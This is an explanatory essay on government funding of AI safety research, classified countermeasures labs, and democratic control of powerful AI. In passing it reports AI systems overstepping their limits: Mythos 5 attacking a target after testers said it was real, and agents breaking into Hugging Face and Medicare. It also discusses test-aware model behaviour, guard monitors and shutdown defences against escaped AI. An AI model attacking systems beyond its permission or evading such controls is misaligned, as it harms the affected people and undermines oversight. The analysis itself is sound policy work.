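Many tools for verifying a treaty are still prototypes, and an AI company has little reason to develop devices that let inspectors check its chips. Governments can pay for this work and for other research that makes AI safer. In *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, a submission to a US government advisory committee, Bengio (2023) asked for more money for academic laboratories to do the open part of this research.

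### Why companies may do too little

Economists call something a public good if any number of people can use it at once and its supplier can't easily exclude those who haven't paid. A published method for detecting deception by an AI model fits this description. A company that pays to develop one gets only part of the benefit, because rivals can copy the method and the public is safer too.

Suppose a safety method costs $100 million to develop and would save six developers $40 million each in accident costs and the public $1 billion. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $60 million, but all six would come out ahead if they split the cost. If the method cost $500 million, the six would refuse to fund it together because they would save only $240 million. Including the public's savings, the total benefit would be $1.24 billion, more than twice the cost.

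A developer could instead keep the method secret and sell a safer product than its rivals. It would then have more reason to pay for the research, but the rivals' models would stay dangerous, and a catastrophe caused by one of them would hurt everybody.

Some findings also hurt sales. Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities in April 2026, and in June the export controls forced it to withdraw the model from public access. The announcement may not have been the only cause, but other developers could conclude that it is safer not to test their models too thoroughly for dangerous abilities.

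Companies pay for a lot of safety research, partly because customers want agents that follow instructions and don't delete their files. The public-good argument therefore predicts too little research rather than none. The shortage should be worst where customers can't see the benefit, such as in research on whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or on the flaws of models not yet built. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. In a UK government press release, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time", though his institute funds such work and so has an interest in saying this.

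### What governments can buy

Testing for dangerous capabilities is the most established kind of publicly funded safety research. In 2024 AISI released Inspect, free software for testing AI models, so that companies, universities and other governments can run the same tests and compare results. AISI also funds outside research on misuse and the protection of critical systems through a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

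Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal calculations. Their work might reveal that a model has recognised a test even when its answers give no sign of this. In 2024 the US National Science Foundation granted $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric, a service led by Northeastern University. Researchers use it to examine and alter the internal calculations of large open-weight models over the internet, without owning the chips needed to run them.

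Research on alignment methods tries to make models pursue the goals people intended. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports that AISI's Alignment Project, an international fund, supports "Scientist AI", a project of Bengio's nonprofit LawZero. LawZero aims to build a system that estimates how likely claims are to be true but has no goals of its own. The system could check an agent's plans and block any that would probably cause harm. Bengio now leads an organisation that benefits from the kind of funding he recommended in 2023, which is a potential conflict of interest, though he made the recommendation before LawZero existed.

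AISI's pilot of confidential computing with Anthropic and OpenMined is an existing example of public support for verification technology. The British government promised more support for such work in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) but did not give a sum.

Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect new biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes the lab as an independent nonprofit with £100 million of public money. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million more, largely as computing power, credits for using their models, and access to restricted models.

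The US defence research agency DARPA ran a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA had the finalists release their systems as open source so that hospitals and utilities could benefit.

### What governments spend

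Public budgets use different definitions of AI safety, and some include a lot of other work.

| Programme | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | $10 million to $11 million in fiscal 2026 | Testing, standards and research at the centre |
| NIST, CAISI's parent agency (US) | At least $55 million in fiscal 2026 | All AI research and measurement, apparently including CAISI |
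| AISI (UK) | £66 million in 2025/26, then £60 million a year | Planned budget before the extra money announced in October 2026 |
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £27 million in the first round | Grants, including money from companies and philanthropists |
| ARIA, an agency for high-risk research (UK) | £184 million in 2025/26, £220 million in 2026/27 | The whole agency; its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million over several years |
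| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years from 2024 | The institute and its research programme |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million | One 2025 tender for outside help with testing general-purpose models |
| Singapore's AI safety institute | S$50 million from 2022 | The research centre that became the institute in 2024, including work on privacy |

The British budgets come from DSIT (2025), the science department that then ran AISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists $11 million for CAISI, while the spending law's explanatory statement, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, allows "up to" $10 million. Rows can also overlap. For example, Amii (2026), a Canadian research institute, reports that Canada's programme pays for four researchers' projects through the Alignment Project. Japan and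 China are harder to compare because Japan's institute is part of a larger technology agency and China's counterpart is a network of existing institutions.

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI without giving the period. If spread over three years, the money would raise AISI's annual budget by two thirds, to £100 million. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $28 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, according to Gates and Szakal, but proposes to cut NIST's laboratory programmes overall by about 14%.

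Private spending is far larger. Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (Collins, 2026). At that rate, Anthropic spends the equivalent of AISI's £60 million in about two and a half days, and of CAISI's $10 million in a little over seven hours. Mike Dixon, a British peer quoted in Computer Weekly, said in July 2026 that the leading global companies were spending about £500 billion that year. This is a round figure from a politician, and it presumably includes chips and data centres. Anthropic's expenses also cover its own safety research and the cost of serving customers, so these comparisons indicate how small the public bodies are, but they don't measure the gap between capabilities and safety research.

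### The one-third proposal

In 2024, Bengio and colleagues addressed that gap by calling on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, an amount they described as comparable to spending on capabilities.

Public funders seem to be well short of this. Britain set aside £2 billion in 2025 for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, of which £240 million was for AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That is 12%, and a third would have been about £670 million. The plan isn't purely a research budget, and other parts of it may also improve safety, so the true share is uncertain. The contrast is greater in the US, where the government pledged $5 billion in July 2026 for the use of AI in scientific research, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific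 research* (Kovac, 2026). CAISI's annual budget is 0.2% of that, though the pledge may cover several years.

The proposal defines safety broadly enough to include making models reliable in new situations and reducing bias, which developers would do anyway to please customers. A company could therefore reach the one-third target by relabelling existing work. A funder would have to specify which projects count, and someone would have to audit the totals.

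It is also unclear whether there are enough good researchers to use the money. If safety's share of spending were roughly the same as its share of publications, raising it to a third would mean increasing it at least elevenfold. According to Griffin, the Alignment Project received over 800 applications and funded 60 projects. This is some evidence that the field could use more money, but the number of applications doesn't show how many deserved funding.

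A government that doubts the quality of applicants can pay for results instead. Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product if it meets a set standard. A government could promise to buy a sensor that reliably detects undeclared training, and would pay nothing if every design failed. The method suits verification better than alignment, because a buyer can test a sensor against people trying to fool it.

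### What the money has produced

DARPA's competition was easy to judge because the organisers knew where they had planted the flaws, so they could also measure what each system missed. That is impossible when nobody knows how many flaws there are. The British government has a weaker measure for two pilots that use frontier AI to defend its systems. The Cabinet Office says the pilots helped find and fix more than 1,000 "potential" vulnerabilities, but that total doesn't show how many an attacker could have used.

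Alignment research is much harder to judge. A funder can count papers or see whether developers adopt a method, but developers might adopt it because it makes a model more useful. The first Alignment Project grants date from February 2026, so they have had little time to produce anything. DSIT estimates that each pound spent on public research brings £8 of net benefits in the long run, but that is an average across all science, so it is weak evidence about a new field whose main purpose is to prevent events that haven't happened.

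AISI may be most useful when it publishes findings a company would prefer to keep quiet, such as its replays of the July accident, in which Mythos 5 attacked a target even after testers had said the target was real. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and in August Congress began asking why. An unpublished test may still help officials and the developer, but universities, other governments and smaller companies can't learn from it.

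### Safety research that advances capabilities

The best-known case of safety research that also advanced capabilities is a method for training AI systems from human preferences, which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. People choose the better of two outputs, and the system learns to produce what they favour. The researchers wanted to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. OpenAI later used the method to make its language models follow instructions, and people preferred the answers of one such model to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. The method also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which intensified the race between developers.

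People still disagree about whether the method reduced risk overall. It made models more obedient, but also much more commercially valuable. Public funding can worsen this trade-off, because open publication gives the method to careless developers as well as careful ones.

A funder can choose safety projects with less spillover into AI capabilities, whereas refusing to fund safety research would not avoid the spillover, since companies would still develop the methods that make money. Checking the location of chips or detecting new viruses faster, for example, does not make a model more capable. Alignment and interpretability research is more likely to do so. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety found in 2024 that scores on many safety benchmarks mostly rise with a model's general ability. A funder could therefore ask applicants to show that their method improves safety by more than a general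 gain in ability would.

### Access, staff and computing power

Publicly funded researchers often can't closely study the most capable models. They can examine every part of an open-weight model, but closed frontier models may have flaws that these weaker models lack. AISI and CAISI test closed models only with the developers' consent, and university researchers usually get no more access than paying customers.

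Bengio and colleagues want regulators to require access for external auditors from the start of a model's development, including permission to inspect its internal workings and retrain it. A legislature could extend this right to approved academic researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a similar rule for very large online platforms, including social media, which must give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks. Access to a model's weights is more sensitive because someone could steal them, so researchers would probably have to work on the developer's computers and accept some limits on what they publish.

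Good staff are expensive. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech by Britain's AI minister. It has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service but far below what a leading company can offer. CAISI has had unusual trouble keeping a director. ABC News reports that the government hired and fired one within days in April 2026, and that the replacement resigned after a few months.

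Public computing facilities relieve part of the chip shortage. A minister told Parliament that Britain has promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh (Clark 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*), and Civil Service World reports plans to expand the country's AI research computing twentyfold. Britain's Isambard-AI machine in Bristol has 5,448 advanced chips. If they performed like the H100s in the earlier example, they would take almost a year and a half to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. However, most safety research doesn't involve training a frontier model from scratch, and retraining an open-weight model or studying its internals requires far fewer chips.

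Companies can also donate computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic are doing for the AI Biosecurity Lab. This costs taxpayers little, but a laboratory that depends on such gifts may hesitate to criticise the donors. This conflict of interest is fairly small for vaccine research but would be much larger for alignment research on the donors' own models. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

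### Drift towards national security

A government may start by funding safety research for everyone's benefit and later redirect it to its own security. In February 2025 Britain renamed AISI from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. In July he also proposed moving the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, towards defence and national security. Lloyd of Effra (2025) described this proposal in *Alan Turing Institute* to a member of the House of Lords who was worried about the institute's other research.

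AISI continued to work on misalignment after its change of name, and launched the Alignment Project several months later. But much of the new British money is for defence against particular threats. The October budget included £165 million for biosecurity and £40 million for a unit to detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience would support much of this spending, and the new unit deals with loss of control as well as misuse. Security agencies have less reason to pay for research on how AI could concentrate power in their own government.

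CAISI's change of direction is more worrying. Gates and Szakal say its planned work includes testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats and promoting America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A body with both jobs has a reason to play down a serious flaw in an American model. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials quoted by ABC News say that officials there now report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think the closer connection might bring the centre more influence and money.

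Congress could give CAISI more protection by defining its duties and budget in law. A House committee advanced a bill to do this in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but a committee vote is an early step, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year. International funding could let research continue if one government stopped contributing. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, for example, gives researchers up to £1 million each, with support from other governments, companies and philanthropists. A funder can also require researchers to publish their results unless the details would help an attacker, though for some defensive work that exception would cover almost all the results.

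## Classified research on defences against dangerous AI

Publishing a defence can help attackers get around it. Bengio therefore wants to keep secret much of his "Plan B", the research on countermeasures in case regulation fails. He wrote in October, in an open letter to AI researchers (*Bengio*, 2026), that he did not believe sufficient government regulation would come in time.

### Aligned AI as a defence

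Bengio's 2023 article describes two attacks that would probably overwhelm human defenders. In one, AI "trolls" study what people post online and persuade each person individually. In the other, millions of computer viruses coordinate in ways that no human team could devise. He argues that defenders facing a smarter-than-human attacker need smarter-than-human help. In his 2024 essay, he calls for classified research to design aligned AI that can provide it.

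In 2023 Bengio said that nobody knew how to build such an AI safely, but he now thinks he has a method. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview with him, explains how LawZero would train its Scientist AI. Today's language models first learn to predict what a person would write next, and then learn to give answers that people reward. Bengio believes that both stages give models goals nobody chose. Scientist AI's training data would instead label some statements as things people said and others as established facts, such as mathematical proofs and measurements. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the model should infer that they hold a false belief.

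A developer could use such a model as a guard that blocks an AI agent's harmful actions. Bengio says he can prove that, under certain training conditions, the chance of the model doing harm of its own accord is extremely small. He also thinks the approach can produce a safe agent. But the proof only helps if developers can meet its conditions, and critics doubt that the method will be as reliable in practice or ready in time.

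A guard also protects people only from agents whose operators install it, and Bengio acknowledges that someone could simply remove it. Society would therefore need defences that work from outside the dangerous system. Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, propose three for the United States:

- An early-warning system would combine incident reports, independent monitoring and intelligence from the operators of infrastructure.
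- An emergency shutdown would let the government halt dangerous computing, including at data centres with their own generators.
- An emergency firewall would cut dangerous foreign AI systems off from American networks.

A shutdown would need rapid approval from an independent authority, followed by review in court and in Congress, and the order would expire automatically. Laws on who may order one can be public, but the signals that set off the early warning probably can't be, since a capable AI system with internet access could read about them and avoid them.

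### A network instead of one laboratory

Bengio would give this research to a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments. In his statement to the US advisory committee, he says the laboratories would work much like academic ones, except that they would share classified results only within the network. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set common safety rules and perhaps pool computing power. It would also work with a global body that included non-democratic countries, because some safety methods should reach everyone. If the research happened to produce something useful for medicine or the climate, the laboratories would pass it on to universities or companies.

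He rules out a for-profit company because its investors would want it to increase sales and keep discoveries from competitors. For example, an AI that can't act on its own is safer but less profitable. He is also wary of direct government control, since a government could use the technology against other countries or its political opponents. The laboratories' rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance.

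In his Senate testimony, Bengio rejects one central laboratory because he expects several teams with different ideas to make faster progress and thinks a network spread over several countries would be more robust. His *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs* calls the danger of relying on one laboratory a "single point of failure". If one laboratory in the network lost control of its AI, the others would have AI of similar strength to respond with. If democracy collapsed in one member country, the rest could still balance its power.

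A simple calculation supports this argument but also shows a weakness in it. Suppose five laboratories each have a 2% chance of failing in a given year.

Chance that all five fail: 0.02^5 ≈ 3 in a billion

Chance that at least one fails: 1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

Bengio's network of five laboratories protects better against political capture than against theft. It is far safer from capture than a single laboratory because the other four can resist, though a failure risk of three in a billion is too optimistic, since laboratories that share methods also share mistakes. Theft is almost five times as likely as with a single laboratory, because a spy who gets into any one of the five obtains the results of all of them.

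LawZero is the nearest existing counterpart. In September 2026, it announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany (LawZero, 2026). The money will help it open a Berlin office and set up a computing partnership in Canada (Soltys, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). But LawZero is one organisation, and Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he planned to publish its theory, so it resembles the open research in his programme more than the secret part.

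Building a defence stronger than the attacker would also be hard on this budget. The sum is a little over US$200 million, about what Anthropic spent every six or seven days in 2025, and a full-scale frontier model would cost billions. In 2023 Bengio assumed that people would probably build rogue AI from the latest published research, so a secret laboratory could stay ahead of it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face and Medicare came from OpenAI, which has far more money than any such laboratory and doesn't publish its best methods. A network that couldn't match such companies would have to use their models and so depend on them.

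### Who clears the staff and audits the work

Governments decide what is classified and who gets a security clearance. An independent laboratory could keep its own results confidential through contracts, as companies do with trade secrets. Bengio's article mostly uses the word "confidential", while his statement to the advisory committee says "classified". With contracts alone, the laboratories could choose their own staff but couldn't read state secrets. Bengio wants them to work closely with national security agencies, both to understand the threats and to put the defences into use. They would need some state secrets for that, so each government would have a veto over who worked with those secrets.

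Nonprofits already do classified research for a single government. In the United States, universities or nonprofits usually run federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, for a sponsoring agency. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal to use four of these centres to test AI models. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so AI developers can't buy influence over them, but the centres must fully disclose their activities to the sponsor. They combine secrecy with independence from companies, but lack the independence from any one state that Bengio also wants.

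Sharing secrets across borders is harder still. A government that supplies a secret normally keeps the right to decide who else may see it, so a Canadian laboratory that used British intelligence might need Britain's permission to send its results to Germany. Bengio suggested "maybe Five Eyes" as members, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already exchange secrets routinely. But this would leave out Germany, which is now paying for LawZero, and the United States, which has withdrawn from such an arrangement before, would dominate the group. British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from the results. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

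One fairly close precedent for a lasting arrangement is Urenco, the company through which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in a 1970 treaty to develop uranium centrifuges together. The three governments supervise it jointly under common security rules, and it still operates. However, poor security at any one site could compromise the whole partnership. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

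Bengio's testimony suggests that auditors could check the laboratories against safety rules set by the international community and the participating governments. These auditors would need clearance from every state whose secrets they read, and they couldn't publish most of what they found. The governments could form a joint team of cleared inspectors, who would report in full to a parliamentary committee in each country and publish a short verdict. That would at least prevent a government from assessing its own work, but the public would still learn much less than it does from even METR's redacted assessments of Anthropic.

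### Which results to keep secret

The case for secrecy depends on the kind of research.

| Result | What an attacker gains if it is public | What others lose if it is secret | A reasonable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test material on weapons | Questions and correct answers that may serve as instructions | A chance to check the test | Keep the material secret, publish the method and overall scores |
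| Newly found vulnerabilities | A way in until owners install a patch | The chance to protect themselves | Tell the software's maker at once, publish after the repair |
| Defensive systems | Knowledge of how to avoid detection | Outside experts who might find flaws | Publish the general design, keep detection rules secret |
| General alignment methods | Usually very little | Safer models from other developers | Publish, unless the method also makes models much more capable |

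Keeping vulnerabilities secret for too long can do serious harm. The NSA discovered a flaw in Microsoft Windows and reportedly used it for more than five years without telling the company. Someone stole the NSA's tool for exploiting it and published the tool in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, attackers used the flaw to spread the WannaCry worm, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

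The case for openness is strongest for alignment methods, because a secret method makes nobody else's models safer. Bengio wants this research to be open, but he would not disclose any advance in AI capabilities that comes out of the countermeasures work.

Defensive systems are the difficult case, because secrecy keeps out the people who would find flaws as well as those who would exploit them. In an invented example, a defence has one serious flaw, each reviewer has a 5% chance of finding it, and the developer repairs it if anyone does. Ten people have the clearance to review it in secret. Attackers who can't see the design have a 10% chance of finding the flaw if it survives. If the design is public, they have a 64% chance. The chance of a successful attack is then:

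Secret, 10 reviewers: 0.95^10 × 10% ≈ 6%

Published, 20 reviewers: 0.95^20 × 64% ≈ 23%

Published, 100 reviewers: 0.95^100 × 64% ≈ 0.4%

With these numbers, publishing is safer only if at least 47 people review the design before attackers get to it. Encryption attracts that much scrutiny because academics have built careers on breaking each other's ciphers. It's less clear that a detector for rogue AI would. AI systems could do much of the reviewing, but attackers would also use them to look for flaws.

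#### The DES cipher

The best-known case of a government agency secretly improving a public defence also comes from encryption. In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) chose an IBM cipher as the US Data Encryption Standard (DES). The NSA helped check it, and the government kept the reasons for part of the design secret. Academics suspected that the NSA had built in a weakness that only it could use.

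In 1990 two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful new method for breaking ciphers and found that IBM's DES cipher resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers, explained why in 1994. IBM had known about the method since 1974 and had strengthened DES against it, but kept this secret at the NSA's request. Researchers working in secret were about 16 years ahead of those who published, and the public had better protection as a result.

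But the NSA had also pressed for a shorter key. According to an internal NSA history, the agency wanted 48 bits, IBM wanted 64, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try, so the compromise made DES 256 times easier to break by brute force than it would have been with the 64-bit key IBM wanted. In 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days.

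The NSA had therefore strengthened one part of the cipher and weakened another, and outsiders could not tell which was which. A later case confirmed that their distrust was reasonable. In 2014, NIST withdrew a standard for generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had put a backdoor in it. If a secret laboratory asked the world to install a defensive AI, other governments would remember this history and would probably refuse unless their own experts could examine the system.

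### What is known of classified AI work

Governments already test AI models in secret, mostly to see whether they could help people with weapons or hacking. In an October 2024 memorandum, President Biden ordered the NSA to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and the Energy Department to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks. He also asked for a plan for classified tests on chemical and biological weapons. How much of this work continued under President Trump isn't publicly known.

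The best-documented example concerns nuclear weapons. In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US arsenal, began testing one of Anthropic's models in a top-secret environment. A company can't do this testing alone, because most of its staff lack the clearance to know which answers are dangerous. The agency and Anthropic later drew on classified knowledge to build a filter that Anthropic could use on public conversations. The filter separates worrying questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones, and in 2025 they reported that it was 96% accurate in preliminary tests.

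The June 2026 executive order added the NSA's classified benchmark for hacking, though the administration has not published the accompanying framework. According to the Federation of American Scientists' proposal, the NSA helps to set the benchmark and its director alone decides which models exceed it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake that delays a harmless product or lets a dangerous one through. Under the proposal, the cleared research centres would run the tests in isolated environments and keep full logs. For each standard, they would report that a model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is undetermined. The NSA's director would still make the final decision. The proposal suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterwards, which are rough estimates for a programme that does not exist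 yet.

Britain's AI Security Institute works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research body, and withholds details of its chemical and biological tests. In 2024 the government set up a Laboratory for AI Security Research with £8.2 million and help from the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The £40 million British unit for AI systems that escape their controls is closer to Bengio's idea, but the amount doesn't show how much of its work will be secret or how much will be research.

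Most of the known work measures what commercial models can do, and there is very little public information about any government building AI to fight a rogue system. Outsiders can't learn much from budgets, because the United States publishes only the total for its national intelligence programme, which was $76.5 billion in fiscal 2024. They can't tell whether countermeasures research hardly exists or is well hidden, which makes it difficult for a legislature to decide whether to fund more of it.

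### One national project

The main alternative to Bengio's network is a single national project modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb. Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI. A few months later, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

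Gladstone AI, a small firm that advises the US government on AI and security (TIME, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*), has published one of the most detailed plans, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). The State Department had earlier commissioned the firm to write a report on catastrophic AI risks (GZERO Media). For the new plan, Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers and former intelligence officers. They conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. If so, China would get much of the research it needs for superintelligence from any American company that came close to building it.

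Under the plan, the Energy Department would probably supervise the project. Most of the specialists doubted that the government could run it day to day, so AI companies would build the system. Investors would receive some of the profits, and the government would pay for security, oversight and research on control. The cost estimate starts with the $300 billion that the largest cloud companies expected to spend on infrastructure in 2025 and adds the cost of extra security. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in total, or roughly $35 billion in today's money.

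AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests building fortress-like data centres, based on the secure rooms where US officials handle classified documents, because model weights are so easy to copy. Harris and Harris think the data centres would have to be new because nobody can add enough security to existing ones. They would also be far from cities, partly because they might attract physical attacks.

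Gladstone's safeguards deserve attention from supporters of any secret laboratory. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently. Overseers would talk directly to researchers instead of relying on managers, and staff would be required to report problems and protected when they did. The project could halt if its security failed or its AI looked too hard to control. Bengio's proposal has much less detail on such internal rules.

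The two designs differ most in their purpose. Harris and Harris want a large and lasting American lead over China, and they say the project must include offensive operations from the beginning, to delay Chinese work as well as to catch spies. Bengio's laboratories could not pursue such a lead under their own rules. Harris and Harris say that no national security professional they spoke to takes proposals for cooperation seriously, because trust is so low. They do support research on chips that could verify a treaty without trust, but expect it to take years.

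Harris and Harris accept that their plan could lead to escalation, even nuclear war, but think sabotage is more likely and that a private race carries similar risks. Critics think this understates the danger. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a visible American project would provoke China to sabotage it or to speed up its own. Harris and Harris say that a project this large would use too much electricity to hide. A rival would therefore know that the project existed but not what it was doing, which seems like the most alarming combination.

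#### What the Manhattan Project shows

The original Manhattan Project is good evidence that a government can do difficult research quickly. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak and produced a working bomb in roughly three years. It also shows that researchers inside a secret project can review each other's work if its managers let them. Its director, General Leslie Groves, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required, but Robert Oppenheimer insisted on regular meetings where scientists at Los Alamos could discuss the whole problem.

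Secrecy nearly caused an accident at the Oak Ridge uranium plant, where workers didn't know enough about the material to store it safely. Emilio Segrè, a visiting physicist, noticed that they were risking an uncontrolled chain reaction, and Los Alamos had to insist that the army let someone explain the danger to the workers. A secret AI laboratory could make the same mistake if it told its security staff or suppliers too little about the system they were handling.

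The secrecy worked better against Americans than against the Soviet Union. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, and most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. The physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing bomb designs to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb, in 1949, was close to a copy. The project also continued after its original justification was gone, since Allied investigators had found by late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience.

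In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, but as Bengio recalls in his open letter, the plan failed within a year. This supports his view that governments should share control of such a project from the start, since agreement may be much harder after one of them has won.

### When defence looks like attack

The history of biological weapons research shows how secret defensive work can alarm other countries. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, but Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme who later moved to America, said he had believed for years that the Americans were secretly continuing theirs. That belief helped him justify his own work, though it doesn't explain why Soviet leaders broke the Biological Weapons Convention.

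In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret American biodefence projects. The CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts, and military intelligence planned to make a vaccine-resistant form of anthrax that Russian scientists had described. The government said the projects were defensive and therefore legal, which was plausible because it needed to understand the threats. But an outsider who saw only the bomb, the factory and the anthrax would have found it hard to tell them from an offensive weapons programme. The United States had not declared the projects in the annual reports that members of the Biological Weapons Convention exchange to reassure each other.

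Weeks later, letters containing anthrax killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent them. But he died before a trial, and a scientific panel found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, people who work on defences can also be a threat.

AI makes defence even harder to distinguish from attack. A system built to find and repair flaws in a power grid's software can also exploit them. If a group of democracies set up secret laboratories, linked them to intelligence agencies and tried to build AI stronger than anyone else's, Chinese officials might see little difference between that network and Gladstone's project, whatever the laboratories' rules said. In the assurance game described earlier, a government holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival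 will too, and such a network would reduce that confidence.

Bengio partly anticipated this problem. He told the advisory committee that the first priority was to talk to China, and that an agreement should include a promise by each side not to use powerful AI to attack the other or destabilise its government or economy. A network could also publish its locations, budgets and total computing power, and let foreign inspectors verify the computing total with the methods proposed for a treaty. It could give China finished defences, such as patches and virus detectors, while keeping the research behind them secret. These measures wouldn't prove that the laboratories weren't preparing an attack, but they would make the laboratories' secrecy easier to tolerate.

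Publishing everything would also contribute to a race, since every laboratory in the world could build on the results. The argument for secrecy is strongest for advances in capability and for weapons material, where this risk is greatest. It is weaker for defences that many people have to trust, and mostly disappears for alignment methods. A much smaller secret programme than the one Bengio described in 2023 might therefore provide most of the benefit. His emphasis seems to have changed. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, in September 2026, he called for countries to work together on AI that is safe by design and did not mention classified laboratories.

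## Democratic control of powerful AI, private or state-held

Bengio designed his network of laboratories so that no single government or company could use its AI to dominate everyone else. That danger exists even without secrecy and even when the AI works as intended. Suppose a head of government has an AI system that understands and obeys every instruction. The leader tells it to find a pretext for postponing an election, list the judges likely to object, and search their private messages for something that would silence them. The system does all of this well. Tests for misalignment would find nothing, because the system has no goals except its operator's.

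In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio describes misalignment that can also exist between an AI's operator and society. Research that makes AI more obedient doesn't correct this misalignment and could make it worse, because an unreliable AI is risky for an operator to use against society. In *National and International Security in an AGI Context*, Bengio (2024) therefore asks whether anyone could control superhuman AI, who would control it, and to what ends.

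Bengio also expects unaccountable rulers to handle powerful AI badly. He argues that dictators can act faster than democracies, but that they trust their own beliefs too much and care more about staying in power than about dangers to the public. He compares them to a machine-learning system that considers only one explanation of its data, whereas a democracy weighs several. The comparison is too generous to democracies, which also make confident mistakes. But if he is even partly right, concentrated power also makes loss of control of AI more likely.

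### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers have always depended on people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, where the coup's opponents had gathered. The coup collapsed within three days. Officials can also resist quietly by delaying an order or leaking it, and workers can strike.

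The number of people matters as well as their courage. Suppose a plot needs 200 people, and each has a 2% chance of refusing or warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

0.98^200 ≈ 1.8%

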